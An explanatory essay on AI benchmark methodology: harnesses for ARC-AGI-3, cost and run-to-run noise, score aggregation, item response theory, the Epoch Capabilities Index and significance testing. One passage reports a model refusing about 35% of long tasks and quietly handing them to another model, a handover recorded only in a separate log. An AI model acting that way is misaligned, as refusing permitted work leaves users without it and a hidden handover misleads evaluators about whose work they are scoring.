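The Provider Adapter uses general features that were available before anyone applied them to these games, while other harnesses are built specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. One of these harnesses, from Duke University, lets the model write Python code to search its record of earlier moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with or without it.

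*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that models can read the games' format well enough to win, which is clearly true of TR87. It also concludes that purpose-built harnesses are useless for measuring progress towards AGI, because success on games their builders have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. The example only partly supports this second conclusion. The harness did carry over to TR87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, but it failed completely on another new game. Its average gain would therefore be a poor guide to its effect on a third.

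Later harnesses have helped on many more games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness and no retraining, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official test.

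Some competition entries change both the model and its harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. The system compresses an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to fit on a single graphics card, has it record confirmed and rejected rules in files, and replaces it after six hours with a further-trained version. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices together, so listing 75.56% as Qwen's score would be misleading.

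### A common interface or the developer's own

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and short prompt, with no added tools. ARC Prize designed it to test how well a general-purpose model plays games its developers did not prepare it for. If an engineer writes strategies for the games into the harness, the score partly measures the engineer's intelligence. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

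OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its own products use. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and both ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, preserve that reasoning. A harness that deletes it therefore tests the models under conditions that OpenAI neither trained nor deployed them for.

The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same few features to work with, and the adapter shows how well each developer's system plays. A common interface can still be unfair if it suits some models better than others. The Decoder reports a dispute of this kind, over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered.

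In response to OpenAI's July results, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs. This distinction seems sensible, and ARC Prize's policy since September has been to label the two kinds of score separately.

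Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including any built-in tools. They expect isolating the model to become increasingly impractical, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. They also argue that a score for the model alone would not represent how the deployed system performs. They add that the human brain also has interacting parts, and that people do not insist on testing these separately when measuring a person's intelligence.

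Events have supported their first argument. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and handed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The handover appeared in a separate log, not in the response, so a tester who read only the responses could have credited Fable with Opus's work. The evaluators reported results both for tasks Fable completed alone and for those where Opus contributed. ARC Prize's minimal interface has a similar limitation, since a model may use tools on its developer's servers that ARC Prize can't see.

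The boundary between model and harness also moves, because developers may build a harness technique into a later model. ARC Prize notes that researchers first added step-by-step reasoning to models from outside, and that OpenAI later built it into o1.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that testing whole systems gives the model credit for its harness, and that tools can change what an item measures. They offer no general solution and want designers to consider the problem for each test. A designer who defines AGI by what a system can do should probably treat the whole system's score as the main result, and use a common interface to find out how much of that score depends on the developer's software.

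### Comparing models with people

Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol that tests people and AI systems under the same conditions, including the answer format. ARC-AGI-3 gives both nearly the same instructions, but other conditions differ. People see a coloured screen, whereas models receive each frame as text. People also remember what they were just thinking, so the adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness is. However, the human participants had no scratch pad.

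The human participants had no code interpreter. ARC Prize therefore treats Astra's results in a harness that can run code as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Giving participants the same tool would help only those who can program, and recruiting programmers would change the group the model is compared with. A simpler solution is to compare people and models without code, then test the model with code separately to see what the tool adds.

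Time is harder to equalise, because a faster chip can halve a model's time without making it more intelligent. Testers can give people enough time that a longer limit would hardly help, and report how long people and models took. The median human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes, so the 30-minute limit probably had little effect on participants' results.

The number of attempts must also match. ARC-AGI-3's participants had only one attempt at each game, but Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or more reasoning effort, and kept the higher score. Keeping the higher score raises the average even if the model and settings stay the same. Suppose a model scores 100 on a game half the time and 50 the other half, for an average of 75. If the tester reruns every 50 once and keeps the better result, the average rises to 87.5.

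### Cost

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and connects the results for the same model at different effort levels. The plot shows when one system is both better and cheaper than another. Cost can also distinguish models with equal scores. For example, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra on the company's combined index of several benchmarks, at about 15% of the cost per task.

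More reasoning can lower the cost of a test. With the adapter, Astra's runs became steadily cheaper as effort increased, perhaps because better thinking before each move meant fewer moves. Testing at low effort cost about $4,000 more than at maximum effort.

ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices, which are what a customer would pay but can change even if the computing involved doesn't. OpenAI charges 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, and 60% less for cached input, which is text the system has already processed. Reports should therefore include the number of tokens and the date of the prices.

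A spending limit is another test condition, since an expensive model may have to stop before it finishes. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more, so none could have finished if ARC Prize had enforced the limit.

To compare people with AI, ARC Prize gives both the fee paid to participants and the cost of the energy their brains use, which is less than a tenth of a cent per game. The fee is more comparable to the retail price of using an AI model, because that price also covers more than electricity.

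### Repeated runs

Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can produce "wildly different results" when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. ARC Prize nevertheless bases each result on a single run. This is understandable, since five runs like Astra's best would cost about $94,000, but it makes small differences between scores hard to interpret.

With 55 games, each game is worth up to 1.8 percentage points. Astra scored 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort. That gap is smaller than the value of one game, so it is poor evidence that the extra reasoning did harm. The 99.9% is also the best of six results, which average 98.3%. Picking the best setting after seeing the scores tends to favour a lucky run and gives an advantage to models tested at more settings.

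A tester who can't afford several full runs could repeat a random sample of the games and report how much the scores vary. Short questions are cheaper to repeat, and Humanity's First Exam gave every model six attempts at each item.

### What a result should state

Before anyone compares two models, the published result for each should state:

- the exact version of the model, and any other model that contributed answers
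- the set of items and the date of the test
- the harness, including the prompt, what the model could remember, and whether the harness's builders had seen the items or similar ones
- the tools available, including web search and code
- the reasoning effort, and how many settings the tester tried
- the limits on time, moves, tokens and spending
- the number of attempts at each item, and which one counted
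- the number of full runs, and the spread of their scores
- the total cost, the number of tokens, and the date of the prices

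## Combining results into one score or a profile

A benchmark designer usually wants to combine a model's results for each ability into one number. Every way of doing this depends on an assumption about whether strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another.

### Adding up ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that it does. Their AGI Score gives a model up to 10 points for each of the ten abilities they took from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and a total of 100 points, or 100%, counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Both are now old, so the results are useful as history and as an example of the arithmetic:

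| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total is equivalent to an ordinary average, since 57 points out of 100 is an average of 5.7 out of 10 across the ten abilities. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than its predecessor, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Its scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. Someone who saw only the totals would miss this and might conclude that OpenAI had covered about 40% of the remaining distance to AGI in two years.

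In an average, a point gained in one ability counts as much as a point gained in any other. If OpenAI had perfected GPT-5's vision without improving its memory, the overall score would have risen to 63%, with memory storage still at zero.

The equal weights also apply only to the ten broad abilities. The score for each is the sum of scores on narrower abilities, which have very different weights. Within on-the-spot reasoning, induction counts for 4% of the AGI Score, while planning and adaptation count for 1% each. Adaptation here means working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's own attempts. GPT-5 failed at this and lost only one percentage point, although the skill is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

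### Stricter averages

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) disputes the assumption that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Human abilities depend on one another (reasoning needs working memory, for example), and in many engineered systems the weakest part limits the whole. On this view, a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every domain, not just a good average.

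One way to enforce this is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product:

(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes it zero. GPT-5 scores 0 out of 10 on memory storage, so its geometric mean is zero however well it reads or calculates. If that score rose to 3, its ordinary average would increase from 57% to 60% and its geometric mean from zero to 54%.

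Both averages belong to a family called generalised means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls towards 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the lowest single score. A model that scores 50% on each of two abilities gets 50% from all four. A model that scores 90% on one and 10% on the other gets 50% from the ordinary average, 30% from the geometric mean, 18% from the harmonic mean and 10% from the minimum.

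Fourati doesn't choose one value of p. The coherence-based measure is the average of M(p) over all values from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the total above, which makes little difference. The geometric mean would otherwise be zero, but it comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces every zero score with one millionth of full marks. The replacement is needed because the formula can't take a zero when p is negative.

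Both scores depend heavily on that number. If the replacement were 1% of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and its coherence score about 36%. Fourati suggests treating the number as the smallest competence that a test can detect, but no ordinary test can detect one success in a million. A model that fails all 100 items on a test might still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. The 24% therefore depends on a constant that the test results do not justify.

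### When one weak result decides

Fourati also applies the method to 17 benchmark scores that Google published with its model Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first for every value of p, but the order of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on which average is used. GPT-5.1 has the higher ordinary average, 58.2% to 56.5%, while Claude has the higher geometric mean, 42.3% to 39.7%.

One benchmark explains the reversal. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model understands what is on a computer screen, GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 leads by the geometric mean too, 46.2% to 42.7%. GPT-5.1 may have been that bad at reading screens, or it may have given its answers in a form the grader wasn't designed to handle, or needed a tool that the test conditions left out. Either of these testing problems lowers an ordinary average by a couple of points,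 but can decide the ranking under a stricter mean.

Small differences between scores near zero also have an exaggerated effect on the geometric mean, because it depends on ratios. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, Claude scored 1.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%. This gap could easily be noise, but it affects the geometric mean as much as a gap between 80% and 50%.

A designer who chooses a strict mean also has to decide whether to apply it within domains as well as across them. Fourati recalculated the ten domain scores with geometric means, and several fell sharply. GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19% because of its zero for adaptation. Its hearing score fell from 60% to 1.4% because it scored zero on rhythm, on musical judgement and on telling speech sounds apart. Such a low hearing score is hard to accept for a model that recognised speech perfectly. Many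 people have no sense of rhythm, and nobody doubts their general intelligence. Fourati treats the lower figures as a sign that the 24% is still too generous, but they could equally mean that strict means go wrong when some of the abilities on the list are not essential.

The one piece of outside support Fourati offers is that the 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where the Pro version scored about 18%. This is weak evidence because the share of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, and scores on an easier set would have matched the ordinary average.

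The complaint about averaging is still right, because a high score in mathematics shouldn't compensate for the absence of an essential ability. But a designer can address this without a strict mean by publishing the average together with a minimum for each essential ability, much as a driving test requires a pass in both theory and practice. Under such a rule, GPT-5 would score 57% and fail on memory storage. This result shows the problem more plainly than 24% does, and it doesn't depend on the difference between a score of zero and a score of one in a million. The minimum is also arbitrary, and a model just below it may not differ measurably from one just above, but readers can see where the minimum is and how close a model came to it.

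### A profile of percentiles

Burnell and colleagues give each system a percentile for each of ten faculties, with no total score. A result such as "better than 70% of adults at reasoning" is easier to interpret than 7 points out of 10.

Their most demanding example is a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, which would match almost anyone in the sample at anything. They considered requiring it to match the best person in the sample instead, but the best score in a sample is very hard to estimate reliably. The 99th percentile is also hard to estimate, though less so, because in a sample of 200 people it depends on the top two or three scores.

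A profile may not produce a ranking. Suppose that, of two models, Larch outperforms 80% of people in perception and 40% in learning, while Spruce outperforms 60% in both. Neither is better overall unless someone decides how much weight to give each faculty. From profiles alone, one model is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well in all ten faculties. If either model were equally likely to lead in each faculty, independently of the others, one model would lead in all ten for only one pair in 512. Real models that do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, so clear wins will be more common, but two closely matched frontier models will probably each lead in at least one faculty.

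Averaging the ten percentiles would restore a ranking, but also the assumption that strengths make up for weaknesses. It would also distort the results, because a percentile depends on how much people differ. Suppose a test of perception has 20 easy pictures and nearly everyone gets 19 or 20 right. A model that gets 18 right is close to the bottom of the human range. On a test of logic where people's scores run from 2 to 18, two more mistakes would hardly change its percentile. Two systems that outperform everybody in the sample also get the same percentile, however different their scores are.

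This is a drawback for anyone who wants a leaderboard, but not a serious one for a policymaker who wants to know what a system still can't do. The protocol also still requires the tester to combine results within each faculty, since each faculty needs several tasks and their results have to be merged into one score per person and per system before the tester can calculate any percentile. Burnell and colleagues mention averaging the task scores as the simplest method, and item response theory as one that might be more robust.

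### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. It comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. A student who scores 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who scores 80% on an easy exam, and these models can estimate the difference in their ability.

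In the two-parameter version, the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The item's discrimination, or slope, is a, which sets how quickly that chance changes as ability moves away from difficulty. When a is 1, a test-taker has a 73% chance of success at one unit above the item's difficulty and an 88% chance at two units above. When a is 2, the chance is already 88% at one unit above.

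Statisticians estimate θ, a and b by collecting many answers from many test-takers and having a computer find the values that best fit those answers. Each test-taker's score then reflects which items they faced as well as how many they got right.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI models are in a similar position to the students. Developers test a new model on this year's benchmarks, while last year's models have scores on last year's benchmarks, which would be too easy for the new model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapted item response theory to combine such results. The research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind did the work, which Google DeepMind funded. Epoch AI now uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

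The formula is the same, except that a model takes the place of the student and a whole benchmark takes the place of the item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. Epoch gathers the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Some come from its own tests, and others from independent leaderboards and developers' reports.
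2. It leaves out any model that does not have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes reveal little about how capable the model is.
3. A computer estimates every C, D and α together, looking for values under which the formula comes close to the actual scores. It uses no information about release dates, companies or computing power.
4. The formula depends only on differences between C and D, so adding 10 to all of them would fit the data equally well, and so would stretching the scale and reducing the slopes to match. Epoch settles the matter by fixing two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.
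5. The estimation produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the average of the range and an interval that contains the true value with 90% probability, if the statistical model is right.

The third step links models with no test in common. Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 1. Willow scores 73% on A and 27% on B. By the formula, Willow's capability is one unit above A's difficulty and one unit below B's, so B is two units harder than A. Pine is tested only on A and scores 88%, which puts its capability two units above A's difficulty. Alder is tested only on B and scores 50%, so its capability equals B's difficulty, which is also two units above A's. Pine and Alder are therefore equally capable, despite their different scores.

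This reasoning depends on the link being reliable. Suppose Willow had practised on benchmark A and would otherwise have scored 50% on it. Then B is only one unit harder than A, Alder is a full unit less capable than Pine, and Willow's practice has inflated Alder's estimated capability. A single bad link matters less when many models connect the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The missing scores are not random, because developers choose which results to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose flattering ones, and relies on its own tests and the independent leaderboards to limit the effect.

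The slopes determine how much a point on the index means on a given benchmark. Epoch AI's example compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

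The steeper benchmark is better at telling similar models apart, but only if their capabilities are near its difficulty.

### Current values

After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported an ECI of 166 for the new model, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied with it, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

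The same newsletter listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points above Lee's figure. Epoch re-estimates all the values together whenever it adds results, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. It is therefore safest to compare values from a single edition of the index. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by five points, but using Lee's earlier figure for Astra would make the lead eight.

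Five points on the index would raise a model's expected score from 50% to 74% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and from 50% to 60% on one like WeirdML. The index has no maximum, so a value of 174 cannot be read as a fraction of the way to AGI. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this equality depends on the choice of formula. A different S-shaped curve could put the models in the same order with different distances between them, and might fit the data almost as well.

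### What one dimension assumes

The index gives each model a single number for capability and assumes that this number and a benchmark's properties are enough to predict the model's score on it, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false, but they adopted it for simplicity, to see whether it would still give useful results.

The formula accounted for 81% of the variation in models' results, on average, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths.

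Estimates are also less reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models have done well on them yet, so nearly all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and the method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics and software, on the same scale as the general one. A mathematics index of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software, against 167 for Fable 5.1. Astra led Fable by two points on the general index, so someone choosing a model for programming by that index alone would have picked the weaker one on software. These differences can shrink. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's mathematics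 score was within one point of its general score by Opus 4.6 and 4.7, after trailing by more in earlier models.

Difficulty on this scale means difficulty for AI models, which makes it hard to add people to the scale. A typical adult's estimated ability would be extremely high based on the vision questions in Humanity's First Exam but very low based on expert science questions, and no single value of C could produce both results. A designer could give each test-taker several abilities instead of one, but would then have to estimate far more numbers from the same incomplete set of scores.

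The index also treats missing abilities very differently from the strict means. If Epoch added a test of long-term memory storage and every model scored zero, the method would treat it as a very hard benchmark and leave the models' values almost unchanged, whereas a geometric mean would reduce every model's score to zero. A benchmark whose results do not follow the order shared by the other benchmarks also has little influence on the scores, because the estimation gives it a shallow slope or a large allowance for noise. Highly specialised models can receive low values for a similar reason, even if they are excellent in their own field.

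## Measuring whether the benchmark separates models

Once several models have scores on a benchmark, its designer can check whether the differences exceed the noise. Suppose model A scores 62% on a benchmark of 400 items and model B scores 66%. The 400 items are a sample of those the designer could have written, and A might have scored higher than B on a different sample.

### Sampling error and paired tests

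The standard error of a score is the typical amount by which it would vary between random samples of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for items that a model gets either right or wrong:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points for each model. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be

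√(2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.4 points

The z-score is the difference divided by its standard error, which here is 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if z exceeds 1.96, because two equally good models would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. Here z is below 1.96, so A and B could easily be equally good.

But the scores are not independent, because both models answered the same items:

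| | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **B right** | 228 | 36 |
| **B wrong** | 20 | 116 |

The 344 items on which the models agree give no reason to prefer either of them. A paired test uses the other 56. If the models were equally good, each would win about half of these, so

z = (36 − 20) / √(36 + 20) ≈ 2.1

The difference is now significant, although neither score has changed. Pairing helps because the two models tend to find the same items hard. If a sample happens to contain many easy items, both scores rise and the gap between them hardly moves. In general, the variance (the square of the standard error) of a difference is

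Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger when the models tend to succeed on the same items. If their successes were unrelated, A and B would have disagreed on about 185 items instead of 56. In this example, pairing reduces the standard error from 3.4 points to 1.9. Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require the results for each item, and many leaderboards publish only totals.

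The paired result is still modest. B's true lead could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 7.7 points.

### Repeated runs, related items and many comparisons

A model may also answer the same item differently on a second attempt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this run-to-run noise from the noise that comes from the choice of items. Repeating the whole benchmark and reporting how much the total scores vary measures only run-to-run noise. That is enough when the test only needs to measure performance on those particular items, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions. But the items in an AGI benchmark are meant to represent a much larger set of possible items, so the tester has to account for both kinds of noise.

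Testers can reduce run-to-run noise by averaging several answers to each item. In Miller's example, where items of every difficulty are equally common, a second answer cuts the variance of a score by a third and four answers cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items. Wang shows how averaging and pairing work together on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

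| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per item | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise usually exceeds item noise once the comparison is paired, so extra runs are often worthwhile when a benchmark is cheap to run. When only total scores are available, Wang suggests using the ordinary standard error of one model's score as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of the difference. For A and B, this gives 2.4 points, which is slightly too high.

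Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to remove run-to-run noise. A model that gets one true-or-false item right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may, at a lower temperature, always get the first right and the second wrong. Repeated runs then agree, but scores vary more from item to item, and averaging the runs can't reduce that variation.

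Related items cause a different error, because the usual formula for the standard error treats every question as independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.44 points, while Miller's formula for clustered items gives 1.34. Humanity's First Exam has the same structure, with 544 items in 136 families of four. If a model always passed or failed whole families, the exam would be only as precise as one with 136 items. The levels of one ARC-AGI-3 game are related too, so a tester should count games rather than levels.

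These errors add up. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the comparison between A and B, the real z would be about 0.9 to 1.3, not 2.1.

Comparing many models also increases the risk of false positives. A leaderboard of 20 models contains 190 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, nine or ten pairs on average would still differ significantly at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the required z from 1.96 to about 3.65. B's lead over A would then no longer be significant, unless the tester had planned that one comparison in advance. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that makes such corrections and handles pairing and clusters.

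### How many items a benchmark needs

Designers can use the same reasoning before they write any items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% level, a paired test needs about

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

items, where V is the variance of the difference between the two models on a single item. When models give one right-or-wrong answer to each item, V is slightly less than the share of items on which they disagree. For A and B it is about 0.14, so detecting a 4-point difference takes about 680 items, a 3-point difference about 1,200, and a 1-point difference about 11,000. With 400 items, a true 4-point lead would be significant only about 57% of the time.

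Miller recommends at least 1,000 items for a new benchmark, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items. That figure is wrong, because the example's assumptions give about 730. The example also leaves out run-to-run noise. With one right-or-wrong answer per item and the amount of noise Miller uses elsewhere in the paper, the number rises to about 3,600. So 1,000 items is a reasonable target only if the tester averages many answers per item or the models mostly agree.

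Few tests of agents come close to this. Wang notes that Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, has fewer than 100 tasks, and suspects that people accept such small numbers because nobody can solve hard tasks by guessing. One success can be convincing when the task is as hard as proving a famous conjecture, but models will fail nearly every test that hard, and those failures provide no information. Once models succeed fairly often, the usual statistics apply. Wang suggests getting more information from each hard task than a pass or a fail.

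ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit for levels and efficiency, which helps somewhat, but 55 games are still few for separating models. With the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points. If every game were scored all or nothing, the unpaired standard error of that lead would be about 8 points, and z would be 1.3. Partial credit makes the true standard error smaller, and pairing the scores by game would probably reduce it further, but the two totals alone do not establish that Fable plays better.

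### Items near the models' own level

The number of items is not everything, because some items are much better than others at telling two particular models apart. In item response theory, the quantity that measures this is the item's information:

I = a² P(1 − P)

As before, P is the model's chance of solving the item and a is the item's slope. The signal is the rate at which the chance of success rises with ability, aP(1 − P). The noise is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, P(1 − P). Squaring the signal and dividing by the noise gives the formula, a²P(1 − P).

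Suppose a is 1.5. If an item's difficulty matches the model's ability, P is 50% and the information is 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56. If the item is three units too easy, P is 98.9% and the information is 0.024, about 1/23 as much. A second model that is half a unit more able would solve the matched item 68% of the time instead of 50%, but the easy item 99.5% of the time instead of 98.9%.

Information from different items adds up, and *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) gives the standard error of a model's estimated ability as

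standard error = 1 / √(total information)

A hundred matched items give a standard error of 0.13 units, while a hundred easy items give 0.64. It would take about 2,300 easy items to reach the same precision as the matched ones.

A steeper slope raises the information peak, which is a²/4, but also narrows it. Doubling a from 1.5 to 3 quadruples the information for a model at the item's own level. For a model three units above that level, the steeper item provides only about 1/22 as much information as the original. A benchmark made entirely of steep items of similar difficulty will therefore separate one generation of models very well but barely separate the next.

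*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) simulated a model that improves steadily during training and calculated which items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were most informative at each stage. The most informative items were very easy at the start of training and very hard at the end. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that a large share of benchmark items carry almost no information, and that the problem is worst for the weakest and strongest models.

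One response is adaptive testing, in which software chooses each item to suit the model's performance so far. Hofmann and colleagues tested this on models in training. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, their method gave steadier results than random sampling and better predicted how models would rank on a related benchmark, with a fiftieth as many items. But adaptive testing can only choose from existing items, so it doesn't help if they are all too easy for the strongest model. Wang adds that when run-to-run noise is high, no small set of items can give a reliable result, however well they are chosen.

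### Four measures of separation

Paired tests compare two models at a time. Researchers have also proposed several numbers to describe how well a whole benchmark separates models:

| Measure | Calculation | Noise it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Separability with confidence | Share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap | Sampling of items |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance between a model's score and the mean score | None |
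| Signal-to-noise ratio | Gap between the highest and lowest scores, compared with fluctuations during training | Late changes in training |
| Discriminability Score | Standard deviation ÷ mean × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart) | None, apart from the fixed 2-point threshold |

The first comes from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, who used it to assess Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult user requests. They estimated each interval by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the score on many random samples of the results. Among 20 leading models of April 2024, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of pairs and an older test, MT-Bench, separated 22.6%. Part of that advantage came from size, since MT-Bench had only 160 prompts. In a fairer comparison of two 250-prompt sets from the same source, the set chosen for quality separated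 86.7% of pairs and a random set separated 75.6%.

This measure is stricter than it needs to be. The intervals for A and B overlap (roughly 57% to 67% and 61% to 71%), although the two models differ significantly in the paired test. Even for independent scores, the gap must be about 40% larger to separate the intervals than to be significant in an ordinary test.

*AutoBencher* uses the mean absolute deviation of model scores because removing a few items may change the ranking of models with nearly equal scores. That is a good reason to want spread, but the measure doesn't account for the number of items, so the same scores give the same result whether the benchmark has 30 items or 30,000.

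Suppose four models score 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% on a hard test, and 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% on an easy one of the same length. The gaps between models are the same on both tests, and so is the mean absolute deviation, at 5 points. With 100 items, only one of the six pairs of models on each test has confidence intervals that don't overlap. With 10,000 items, all six do. But the Discriminability Score is 0.45 for the hard test and 0.06 for the easy one, because it divides the spread by the mean. The signal-to-noise ratio divides both the signal and the noise by means, so the means largely cancel out.

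### Predicting decisions from small models

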